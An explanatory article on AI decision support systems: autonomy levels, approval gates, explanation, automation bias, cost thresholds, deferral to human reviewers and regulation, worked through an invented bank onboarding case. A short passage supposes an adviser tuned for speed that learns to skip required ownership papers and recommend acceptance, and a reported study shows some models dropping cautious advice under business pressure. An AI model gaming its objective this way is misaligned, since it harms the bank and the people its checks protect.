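# AI decision support with limited autonomy and required explanations

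## What separates an advising system from an acting one

A decision support system is software that informs a decision a person has the authority to make. Such systems became a separate research field in the mid-1970s. Loan officers use them to check an applicant's credit, and since 1992 one has used sensor readings from Italy's Ridracoli dam to diagnose the dam's condition.

Somebody else has to act on an advising system's output. The gap between advising and acting has narrowed, because a language model with access to software tools can draft a recommendation to open a bank account and, with one more permission, open the account itself. The difference between an advising system and an acting one therefore depends more on permissions than on technology. The most important permission is execution authority, the permission to put a decision into effect, which either a person or the system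 may hold.

In an invented example, a furniture importer applies for a business account at a bank. Two of its three owners are people who live locally, and the third is a holding company abroad with 30% of the shares. Before opening the account, the bank has to find out who owns the importer, compare the owners' names with sanctions lists and judge whether the payments the importer expects make sense for a furniture business. It then accepts the importer, refuses it or asks for more documents. The closest published case is probably the supplier onboarding example in *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), in which a buyer's agent asks new suppliers for quotes, evaluates the replies and decides whom to contract with.

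### Automation and autonomy

Calvanese and colleagues, who research business processes and software agents, distinguish automation from autonomy, though people often use the words interchangeably. In their usage, an automated system executes predefined steps exactly as specified. An autonomous system takes in its situation, reasons about it and chooses how to act towards a goal, within a set of obligations, permissions and prohibitions.

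A system can be automated without having any autonomy in this sense. In the late 1970s, an operator at MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory could record a string of commands for a mechanical arm to grip a nut, turn it and pull. If the arm met more than a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, and the program looped back for another turn. Otherwise, the arm dropped the nut in a box. The operator had fixed every step and test beforehand, including the branch that looked a little like judgement.

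At the bank, a script is the same sort of automation if it fetches the importer's register entry, checks each name against a sanctions list and stops on a match. A system has autonomy if it finds the foreign holding company, picks a foreign register to search and chooses its next query based on the last one's results, even if it only produces a memo.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines autonomy differently, as the extent to which an agent's designers built it to act without user involvement. The memo-writing system may score low on that definition, since a person has to do everything that follows from the memo, but it scores high on the one Calvanese and colleagues use. Most scales of autonomy, including the one below, measure something close to Feng and colleagues' definition.

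### From undersea robots to five levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators. Their ten-level scale of automation runs from a person doing everything by hand to a machine that needs no human involvement. Several recent schemes for AI agents descend from this scale. One of them, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), traces the descent from the undersea scale through the levels of driving automation that carmakers and regulators use.

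A single ladder of automation levels doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the bank's case, fetching the importer's register entry is acquisition, rating the firm's risk is analysis, choosing to accept or refuse the firm is selection, and opening the account is implementation. The bank could automate the first two stages completely and leave the last entirely to its staff. The paper recommends choosing levels mainly by their effect on human performance, because automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it (see automation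 bias, below). The machine's reliability and the consequences of wrong actions are secondary criteria.

The scale that best fits advising and acting systems comes from medicine. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels for clinical systems. Some of these systems can now prepare orders, write to patients and start multi-step workflows. Little in the definitions is specific to hospitals, so they also apply to the invented bank.

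| Level | Name in Liu and Liu | The importer's application |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system fetches the register entry, lists the three owners and marks that nobody has recorded who owns the holding company. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The system recommends asking for the holding company's ownership papers and gives its grounds. The analyst writes the request, or does something else. |
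| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The system writes the request and queues it. The request leaves the bank only after the analyst approves it for this customer. |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The bank has given the system standing permission to request missing papers and to open accounts for firms with simple domestic ownership. The request to the importer goes out at once; the decision on its account goes to an analyst. |
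| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The system opens the account, watches the payments, revises the importer's risk rating and changes what it checks as the business changes, with no approval along the way. |

Liu and Liu assign a level to each pairing of task and action within a workflow, not to a whole product, so the bank's software might work at A3 for reminder letters and at A1 for refusals. The level depends on who holds execution authority and whether a person authorises the individual case. Liu and Liu also describe a deployment by how strongly its output influences the decision, how far its actions reach in time, and how far its scope can adapt.

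### The two boundaries that matter most

At A2, unlike at A1, the system prepares actions that are ready to run. An analyst who accepts advice at A1 still has to write the letter, and may well notice while writing it that the holding company's name is wrong, whereas at A2 the letter is already written and she only has to approve it. Liu and Liu therefore require authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. On a natural reading, "explicit" rules out a design in which the letter goes out if nobody objects within an hour. An analyst who clicks through without opening the file has not given informed approval, and one who approves forty customers with a single button has not approved any case in particular.

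That approval disappears between A2 and A3. Someone at the bank still gave permission, but months earlier, by approving a rule for a class of customers. Liu and Liu describe this as execution without "contemporaneous, case-specific authorization". If the system opens an account for a front company, which no analyst has reviewed, either a manager defined the class too broadly or the system put the company in the wrong class.

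Other writers on medicine also emphasize the step from advising to acting. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, treats drafting a set of orders for a clinician's approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency, and argues that oversight is most useful before a serious or irreversible action. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places its critical transition between advisory support and delegated execution. Some evidence suggests that practitioners make this distinction without a taxonomy. In the interviews behind *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, physicians and nurses distinguished consulting a tool from delegating parts of a workflow to it, although the briefing had not explicitly drawn that distinction. They were describing what they expected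 of such systems, so the interviews show how people think about delegation but provide little evidence of how it works in practice.

"Approval" means different things on different scales. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At their approver level, the agent involves the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs a sign-off for a consequential action, and otherwise proceeds without approval. That is closer to A3 with some approval gates (points where the system must stop until an authorised person approves) than to A2, where a person approves every case. A supplier who promises "human approval" could mean either.

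A level of autonomy also doesn't measure how capable a system is or how much harm it can do. Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent can work at low autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a large enterprise's framework for its own AI, applies this distinction in reviews, where a capability assessment informs but does not determine how much autonomy the company allows. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* treats autonomy and impact as separate axes. Its example is two tools at the same level of autonomy, one that summarises internal paperwork and another that explains a consent form to trial participants. Similarly, at the bank, advice to refuse a customer can do more damage than an automatic reminder letter.

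The A0 to A4 scale is useful, but it is still a proposal in a viewpoint article. Liu and Liu apply it to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios, and they call for independent evaluation, including of whether assessors agree on the classification. They also reject the idea that a system should move to higher levels over time; A1 or A2 may remain the right level permanently.

### Limits on actions, on objectives and on explanation

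At the observer level described by Feng and colleagues, the agent is fully autonomous and the user can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Three kinds of limit keep a system below that level of autonomy.

Limits on actions are the most familiar kind. The bank can let its system read company registers but not access the account-opening software, or allow it to issue letters but not refusals. The American Medical Association recommended this kind of limit in a non-binding framework for clinical AI agents, released in October 2026. According to Kallur's summary in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, providers should define what the AI may do, under what conditions and with what oversight, and should assign responsibility for the outcomes.

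A system can stay within every limit on its actions and still serve the bank badly because its objective is wrong. Suppose the bank tunes its adviser to shorten the time from application to account. The adviser cannot open accounts, but it can learn to recommend acceptance on little evidence, since each request for papers adds a week. Limits on objectives cover what the system should aim for and what it must not sacrifice to get there. In the design by Calvanese and colleagues, an organisation restricts its agents through both their goals and rules of conduct.

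A system may also be required to explain its recommendations. A bank, for example, might refuse to let any recommendation reach an analyst without the facts and the rule behind it. Calvanese and colleagues would write such requirements into each agent's specification, including the situations that call for an explanation and the techniques the agent may use to produce one. Their reasons are trust, accountability, the detection of bias and proof of legal compliance. The word "explanation" covers several different things.

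### Grounds, models and records

Suppose the bank's system recommends accepting the importer. The analyst asks for an explanation and reads that no owner appears on a sanctions list, that the expected payments suit a furniture business and that the bank's rules allow acceptance in such cases. The facts, rules and reasoning offered in support of a recommendation are its grounds. The analyst can check them, dispute them and pass them on to the customer.

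The bank's risk department may want an account of how the model works. It might learn that the risk score depends heavily on the country of registration and that the developers fitted the model to past files in which foreign owners were rare. That helps the department decide whether to use the model at all, but the analyst can't tell from it whether this importer is honest.

A year later, an auditor will probably ask for the step record, a log of the steps the system carried out, with their inputs and outputs. Suppose the log shows one register query, which returned three owners, and sanctions searches for the two local people but not for the holding company. The grounds the analyst read were fluent and relevant, but one of them was not supported by any step the system had carried out.

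A complete step record would have revealed the missing search, but not why the model weighed the evidence as it did. Calvanese and colleagues treat trace logs as support for explainability, which they define as the ability to articulate the rationale behind decisions. Sales documents can easily blur the distinction between a record of steps and a rationale. If a law or contract requires "an explanation" without specifying which, the result may be whichever is cheaper to produce.

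### Automation bias, and four ways to answer it

A1 and A2 depend on the analyst being willing to disagree with the system. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. It leads to errors of commission, where a person carries out a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In one aviation experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted they would only have reduced the power to idle.

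An analyst who accepts the importer because the system recommends it, even though she can see the unexplained holding company, makes an error of commission. If she did this with every file, the bank's nominal A1 system would operate at something close to A3, without the testing or boundaries that should be in place when a bank deliberately gives a system that authority. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of their approver level.

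There are four competing views on how to keep such systems reliable and answerable. The first is that a person should make every decision, and the system must give that person reasons they can check. The second is that the system should follow the organisation's written procedure, so that others can compare what it did with what the rules require. The third is that the system should act alone on the kinds of case where tests have shown it to be reliable, with a safety case (a documented argument from evidence) supporting each grant of authority. The fourth is that the institution must prove that its human oversight catches errors before counting it as a safeguard.

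## What the system is told to aim for, and when it must hand over

The system might predict a 6% chance that the furniture importer is a front company. To turn that prediction into a recommended action, such as holding the application, somebody has to judge how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the data don't contain that judgement. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the example of a large credit card payment, which a bank can rationally refuse even if it is most likely legitimate.

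When the system is a language model, the judgement about how to weigh different mistakes is easy to miss. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that a prediction is an input to a decision, whereas a language model's recommendation is a proposed action with a rationale attached. A recommendation to "accept" already reflects a weighing of those mistakes, whether or not anyone at the bank took part in it.

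### The threshold for holding an application

If we ignore requests for documents, the bank can either clear an application, which opens the account, or hold it, which keeps the account closed. Let p be the chance that the customer is bad, C_FP the cost of holding a good customer (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of clearing a bad one (a false negative). Correct decisions cost nothing.

Holding is a mistake only if the customer is good, which has a chance of 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Clearing is a mistake only if the customer is bad, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Holding is therefore cheaper when

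p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule: hold when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If holding a good customer costs 1 and clearing a bad one costs 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The importer's 6% risk is above the threshold, so the bank should hold the importer, even though it is 94% likely to be honest. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 100 and 2,000 would give the same threshold.

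Medical statisticians use the same formula to decide when to treat a patient. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio of harms as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. One can also calculate the ratio from a chosen threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

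The same reasoning applies to a bank that never discussed costs. Elkan notes that standard learning methods aim for accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 50%. A developer who keeps that threshold has decided that opening an account for a front company is no worse than turning away an honest importer. Someone more senior should probably make that decision.

The threshold also depends on whose harm the bank includes in the formula. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset of synthetic bank account applications based on real ones, includes a warning that a false alarm can leave a person without an account or access to credit. Models trained on the underlying data tend to raise more false alarms for clients aged 50 and over. If the bank counted the harm to applicants and raised C_FP from 1 to 5, the threshold would rise from 4.8% to 20%.

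Cost tables are also easy to get wrong. Elkan criticises one published with a dataset of German loan applicants. It sets the cost of refusing a good customer at 1 and of refusing a bad one at 0, although the bank's cash position after a refusal is the same either way. The table mixes up missed profits and actual losses. In this example the mistake doesn't change the decision threshold, but it makes the totals wrong, which matters if the bank wants to know whether the system pays for itself.

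All of this assumes that p is accurate, so that about one in twenty customers with a score of 5% turns out to be bad. Because bad customers are rare, developers often train the model on a more balanced sample, which makes the scores too high. Elkan derives a correction, assuming that good and bad customers otherwise look the same as in the training sample. If half the customers in the training sample were bad but only one in a hundred real customers is, a score of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 1%, and the bank should clear the customer. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards.

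### When a reviewer is worth the cost

The system has a third option, deferral, which means handing a case to a person instead of recommending or acting. Suppose a review carries a penalty of 0.5, half the penalty for holding a good customer.

If the reviewer never errs, referral has an expected loss of 0.5 whatever the risk, p. Clearing has an expected loss of 20p, which exceeds 0.5 when p is above 0.5/20, or 2.5%. Holding has an expected loss of 1 − p, which exceeds 0.5 when p is below 50%. The system should therefore refer every case with a risk between 2.5% and 50%.

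A more realistic reviewer misses 20% of bad customers, though to keep the sums simple, she still never holds a good one. A referred customer has a 0.2p chance of being bad and getting past her, and each such miss costs 20, so referral now costs 0.5 + 4p. Clearing costs more than referral when 20p > 0.5 + 4p, which gives p > 0.5/16, or about 3.1%. Holding costs more than referral when 1 − p > 0.5 + 4p, which gives p < 0.5/5, or 10%. The band for referral has shrunk from 2.5–50% to about 3.1–10%.

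| Risk p | Clear | Hold | Refer, perfect reviewer | Refer, reviewer who misses 20% | Cheapest with the second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.54 | Clear |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.66 | Refer |
| 8% | 1.60 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.82 | Refer |
| 30% | 6.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.70 | Hold |
| 60% | 12.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.90 | Hold |

At 30%, holding the application costs less than referring it, because a front company that is referred has a one-in-five chance of getting through. This is surprising, since most people would want a human to look at a customer with that score. However, seven in ten of the customers held at that score would be honest. If a bank thinks they deserve a person's judgement, it has a reason for referral that isn't in this table, and it should either raise C_FP or require the review regardless.

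If the reviewer missed 47.5% of bad customers, the band would disappear and the bank would do better if it never asked her. A later section covers the evidence on how often real reviewers miss things.

These bands describe a system at A3, which acts alone outside them. At A1, where the analyst decides every case, the bank could use the bands to choose which of her files come with a recommendation.

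### From rejecting to deferring

The calculation with a perfect reviewer is a version of the reject option, which *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) analysed for pattern recognition systems. The underlying rule, Chow's rule, assigns a loss of 1 to either kind of error and a loss of c to declining to answer. For two classes, the machine should decline whenever the probability p lies between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers only when p is below 20% or above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine doesn't need an exact value of p. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same answer because both are above 80%.

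Chow's rule applies a constant penalty whenever the model declines a case, as if the outcome after declining were always equally good. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the constant with the reviewer's own loss on each case and called the result learning to defer. During training, the developer minimises the sum of the model's error on the cases it keeps and the reviewer's error on the cases the model passes on. Madras and colleagues prove that the reject option is the special case in which the reviewer has the same loss on every case.

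Their example is a model that is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma, a skin cancer. Under Chow's rule, it should pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should keep those cases despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if a reviewer treats one group unfairly, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases. Madras and colleagues report gains in accuracy and fairness in simulations with reviewers who were biased, inconsistent or better informed than the model. They used semi-synthetic data because real decisions are hard to obtain and evaluate.

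Later methods need less information about the reviewer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) shows how to train the model and its deferral rule from samples of an expert's decisions. The method in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) needs only one expert's answer per training case, and also limits how many cases each person can take. In fraud detection tests, it cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives. The nine analysts on each team were synthetic, so the result shows that the allocation method works but is weak evidence about real people.

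A full queue effectively raises the fee for each review. If the fee rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the band for the reviewer who misses 20% shrinks to between 4.4% and 6%. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the general rule that consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss is greater than the fee. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) tested a method based on this kind of rule on one dataset, using a range of fees. The method consulted experts every time when they were free, 39.9% of the time at a fee of 1.6, and never at 6.4. Always consulting at the highest fee would have more than doubled the total cost.

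### Prediction sets

A bank that doesn't trust its model's probabilities can instead use a prediction set, which is a list of possible outcomes. This is a weaker output, but it comes with a guarantee. A method called conformal prediction builds the set so that it contains the right outcome at a chosen rate, say 95%. The developer takes past applications that the model didn't train on and scores how poorly the model's output fitted each true outcome. She then picks a cutoff that covers about 95% of those scores. For a new application, the set includes every outcome whose score falls within the cutoff. The guarantee holds if new applicants resemble the past ones. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that the method needs only data, not a model of how the data arise.

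The importer's set might be "good", "bad" or "good or bad", and the third is an obvious reason to defer. The robot-planning method KnowNo, for example, asks for help whenever its set contains more than one reading of the user's intention.

The guarantee is only an average over all cases, which is a serious weakness here. If one applicant in a hundred is bad, the bank can label every applicant "good" and be right 99% of the time, meeting the 95% guarantee while missing every front company. To prevent this, the bank would have to require 95% coverage among bad applicants separately. The average can also hide errors in an action the bank rarely takes. If it refuses 20 applicants out of 1,000, all 20 refusals could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) addresses this second problem with sets whose guarantee holds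 for each action taken.

The analyst also needs a rule for choosing an action once they have a set. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that someone who wants a high-probability guarantee on the outcome, rather than the best average, should choose the action whose worst case within the set is least bad. For the set "good or bad", the worst-case loss is 20 if the bank clears the importer and 1 if it holds it. Referral to the perfect reviewer always has a loss of 0.5, so the bank should refer. With the reviewer who misses 20%, referring a bad customer has an average loss of 4.5, so the bank should hold.

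That policy is cautious, and it discards information. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) observes that these sets give no quantitative assessment of risk. Applicants at 4% and 40% could receive the same set and so the same treatment, although the expected costs above favour a review for the first and a hold for the second. If the bank has reliable probabilities, it should probably use them.

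### Asking for help rarely, but when it counts

All the methods so far were built for a machine that produces one answer. An agent that works through many steps can ask for help in many ways, such as questioning its user, querying a database or consulting an expert. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls all of these support, and proposes that agents seek it as rarely as possible while keeping the missed-support error under a limit. This error is the share of cases in which the agent acted alone, out of all the cases where support would have materially improved its output.

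Under this definition, the best policy is again a threshold. Every request for support carries the same penalty, but some are much more likely to help, so the agent should start with those and continue until the missed-support error is within the limit.

Nobody learns whether support would have helped unless the agent requests it. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm therefore requests support every time the score is above the threshold and occasionally, say 10% of the time, when it is below. If support helps in one of these below-threshold checks, the threshold drops sharply, because at a 10% rate each check represents ten similar cases. The threshold rises a little if support helps in a case above it, and stays the same if support makes no difference.

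They prove that this keeps the error near the chosen limit whatever the cases look like, but the guarantee needs a lot of data. With spot checks at 10% and a step size of 0.05 (both typical of their experiments) and 95% confidence, their formula allows the error to exceed the limit by about 69 percentage points after 1,000 cases in which support would have helped, and by about 6 points after 100,000 such cases. In their experiments the error settled near the limit much faster, but a bank with a few hundred front companies a year couldn't rely on the proof.

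The experiments covered medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and competition mathematics, with three fairly small models that newer ones have since overtaken. The models asked for help too often on some tasks and too rarely on others. On the mathematics problems, Gemini-2.5-Flash asked 65.4% of the time, although help turned a wrong answer into a right one in only 4.2% of cases. In diagnosis, Qwen-2.5-7B failed to ask in 70.8% of the cases where more evidence would have helped. One family of learned scores requested support less often than the models did in all twelve combinations of model and task, while missing helpful support at the same rate. Thresholds on the models' stated confidence gave erratic results, and sometimes led to more requests than the models made without them.

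These results are more about efficiency than safety, because Kiyani and colleagues set each limit at the model's own rate of missed support, which ranged from 10.8% to 71.4%. The measure also ignores cases in which support does harm. Extra medical evidence corrected Qwen's diagnosis in 10.6% of cases, but its overall accuracy fell from 37.4% to 36.9%, so the evidence must have replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in about 11% of cases. In the mathematics task, which is meant to represent collaboration between people and AI, the expert was another language model.

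### Prices and prohibitions

Thresholds give each mistake a penalty that a large enough benefit can outweigh. A bank may want to rule out some mistakes whatever the benefit. Suppose the adviser from the previous section, whose objective is to shorten the time to a decision, gains 1 point for every day saved and loses 4 for recommending acceptance without the holding company's ownership papers. If waiting for the papers takes a week, skipping them gains 7 points and loses 4, so a system that maximises its score will skip them. A penalty of 8 would prevent this, but if a foreign register took two weeks to reply, skipping the papers would gain 14 points and the system would skip them again.

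A hard constraint removes the trade-off. For example, the system must not recommend acceptance without the papers, however long they take. An organisation's written procedure, discussed in a later section, contains many such rules.

*Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, but it also presents objections to constraints. A constraint can draw a sharper line than the problem warrants. Whether the importer's expected payments make sense, for example, is a matter of degree. Moderate tuning of a penalty may be good enough, and training a model under constraints is difficult. A model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may also break it on new cases, though the paper argues that penalties generalise no better. It also mentions a practical advantage of constraints. Some methods automatically raise the weight on a constraint until the model complies,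 and a weight that never stops growing often means that the constraint is impossible to satisfy.

A penalty can also appear to work when it doesn't. In an experiment in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), a network had to learn a curve that never falls, but the penalty applied only at a fixed grid of points. The penalty went to zero while the curve still dipped between those points. For a rule as simple as "no papers, no acceptance", the bank can avoid this problem by having ordinary software, rather than the model, check that the papers are on file before any recommendation reaches the analyst.

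### When the target is wrong

Thresholds and constraints don't help if the system predicts the wrong thing. The best-known case is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* that it predicted each patient's future cost as a stand-in for their need for care. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

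The algorithm predicted costs well, so a test of its accuracy on costs would have found nothing wrong. The bank could easily make the same mistake. It doesn't know which past customers were bad, only which ones its analysts reported. A model trained on those reports predicts which customers analysts would find suspicious. If the analysts were quick to report foreign owners, p will be too high for the importer.

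### What the vendor has already decided

Most organisations buy access to a language model that its vendor has already trained towards goals such as safety and honesty, a process known as alignment. Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, asks how far a customer can still shift such a model's recommendations. He calls the range of reachable recommendations the behavioural feasible set.

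Park measures how strongly a model favours the more cautious of two options under neutral wording. The stronger the preference, the further the model has to move to favour the other option. He measures this distance in nats, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A model that picks the cautious option 90% of the time has to move at least 0.51 nats to reach even odds, and one that picks it 99% of the time has to move at least 1.61. Vendors don't publish how far their models can move, so Park tested whether pressure could push them past even odds.

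He wrote 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing and monitor the levels or halt production to find the source. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: duties to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition. A reversal means that a model that favoured the cautious option under neutral wording chose the other option more than half the time under pressure.

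| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured caution at first | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The two commercial models never reversed on physical safety or honesty. They differed most on the welfare of third parties, where GPT reversed in 78% of the tests and Claude in 11%.

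In a second study, the two Llama models ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions. Before alignment, the model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After alignment, those figures were 28% and 42%. The rankings were almost as lopsided as before, so alignment replaced one set of priorities with another. A company that adopts either model without testing it won't know which priorities the model has.

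Not every failure to reverse is a defect. All three kinds of pressure favour the less cautious option, and many food companies would want an adviser that keeps recommending caution about contamination. The unaligned model's flexibility is also less impressive than it looks. In the dilemmas where it favoured caution, it did so only 58% of the time on average, falling to 43% under pressure. With 50 answers per test, chance alone can move a result by several points, so some of those reversals may be random variation in a near-even split.

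The comparison between the two Llama models also can't separate the effect of training in values from that of training to follow instructions, since the second model had both. Park had no unaligned version of GPT or Claude to compare. He concludes that "prompting harder" is no remedy where a model never reverses, but he deliberately kept his prompts simple and didn't test detailed instructions or a company's written policy. He therefore didn't test the case that matters most to the bank, in which a legitimate rule requires something other than the model's default.

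The bank can test this itself before it buys. It could submit the importer's file many times under each policy it might plausibly adopt, strict or lenient on foreign owners, and see whether the recommendation changes. If the system recommends holding under all of them, the vendor has in effect set the ratio of C_FN to C_FP. Park advises repeating such tests whenever the vendor updates the model, because an update can change the answer even if the bank changes no settings.

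## The view that a person decides and the system shows its grounds

A bank that runs Park's tests may find that its system weighs mistakes in a way nobody at the bank chose. On the first of the four views, this is acceptable as long as the system only advises. The system shows the analyst its grounds, and she decides whether to accept the furniture importer, overruling the system when its grounds are poor. The system stays at A1, or at A2 if it also prepares the letters.

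The best argument for this view is that the analyst often has information the system lacks. Suppose she met the importer's accountant last week and saw papers naming the family behind the foreign holding company. The system estimates the risk at 6%. If that figure comes mostly from the unknown owner, the papers should lower it, perhaps below the 4.8% threshold for holding the application. If it comes from the expected payments, the papers hardly matter. She can't tell which from the score alone, so she can follow or ignore it but can't combine it with what she knows.

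She also has the authority to decide, and with it the duty to give reasons. If the bank refuses the importer and the importer complains, she or her manager will have to defend the refusal, and "the score was high" is a weak defence. Copying the system's reasons into a letter doesn't help if she had no way to find out whether they were wrong. On this view, therefore, the system must explain its grounds, and the person must be able to check them before she decides.

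### Asking MYCIN why and how

This idea dates to the 1970s, when researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a system that advised physicians on bacterial infections. It used several hundred rules that the researchers had acquired from experts. Under one rule, a round, gram-negative organism (gram-negative is a result of a standard laboratory stain) was probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8. MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it searched for rules that could settle the identity, then tried to establish their conditions from other rules or the physician's answers.

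Whenever the program asked a question, the physician could type WHY, then HOW about any statement in the reply. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a session. The program's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The physician typed WHY, and the program replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category. MYCIN had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the patient had also caught the infection outside hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence", again 0.8, that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. The program printed the rule's number underneath. The physician typed WHY again and learned that a further rule used the category to identify the organism.

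The physician then asked HOW the program knew that the organism was facultative. The program cited a rule that had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When asked the same about the gram stain, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the physician had answered. This is probably the most useful answer in the session, because a physician who doubts the program's inference can dispute the rule, but one who doubts the stain has to go back to the laboratory result.

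MYCIN could answer in this way because it kept a record that the researchers called a history tree. Each point in the tree recorded a goal, the rules the program had tried for it, and whether they had succeeded. WHY moved up the tree to the goal that a question served, and HOW moved down to the evidence. Because the tree included failed rules, the program could also explain why it hadn't reached some other conclusion. The researchers had written all the rules using 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could turn any rule into a readable sentence.

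The resulting explanation was faithful, meaning that it reported what produced the output. The grounds and the step record came from the same tree, so they had to match. A language model has no such tree. It can write a fluent answer when asked why it gave an output, but that answer is another output and may not match the computation that produced the first one.

Even MYCIN could explain its advice only by citing its rules. Clancey, one of the researchers, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that these rules rested on deeper knowledge of disease that the program didn't contain. One rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The program could print this rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. A physician would need to know the reason to judge when a dangerous infection justified an exception.

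Darlington, writing on expert systems, cites a study which found that explanation was physicians' most important requirement for a computer system that gives advice. The study is evidence about what makes physicians willing to use a system, but it doesn't show that explanations help them catch its mistakes. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use.

### The American test for software that only advises

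American law uses the ability to check a recommendation to help decide which medical software needs regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and those include a good deal of software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision support software from the definition of a device. The agency explains how it applies the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

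1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
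4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that its maker doesn't intend her to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The first criterion excludes a program that reads X-rays, however well it explains its output. The third excludes software that advises patients directly. The fourth comes close to putting this section's view into law, because it makes regulation as a device depend partly on whether a professional can check the software's advice. FDA recommended in its 2022 guidance that makers describe the software's inputs, logic and supporting evidence in plain language, and that the software flag missing or unusual patient data.

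This gives companies a commercial reason to show their software's grounds, since a product that meets all four criteria avoids device regulation. But the fourth criterion concerns what the software enables and what its maker intends, so a product could meet it even if busy doctors never opened the explanation.

The January 2026 guidance relaxed FDA's position on single recommendations. Under the 2022 version, software that named one specific treatment instead of a list of options failed the third criterion. FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other criteria. This is sensible, since padding a list with bad options helps nobody, but it makes the fourth criterion more important, because a doctor given a single option can accept it without having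 to compare alternatives.

Despite this leniency, FDA still counts software as a device if it is intended to guide time-critical decisions. That fits the fourth criterion, because a doctor with two minutes to act can't independently review a recommendation, however good the explanation is.

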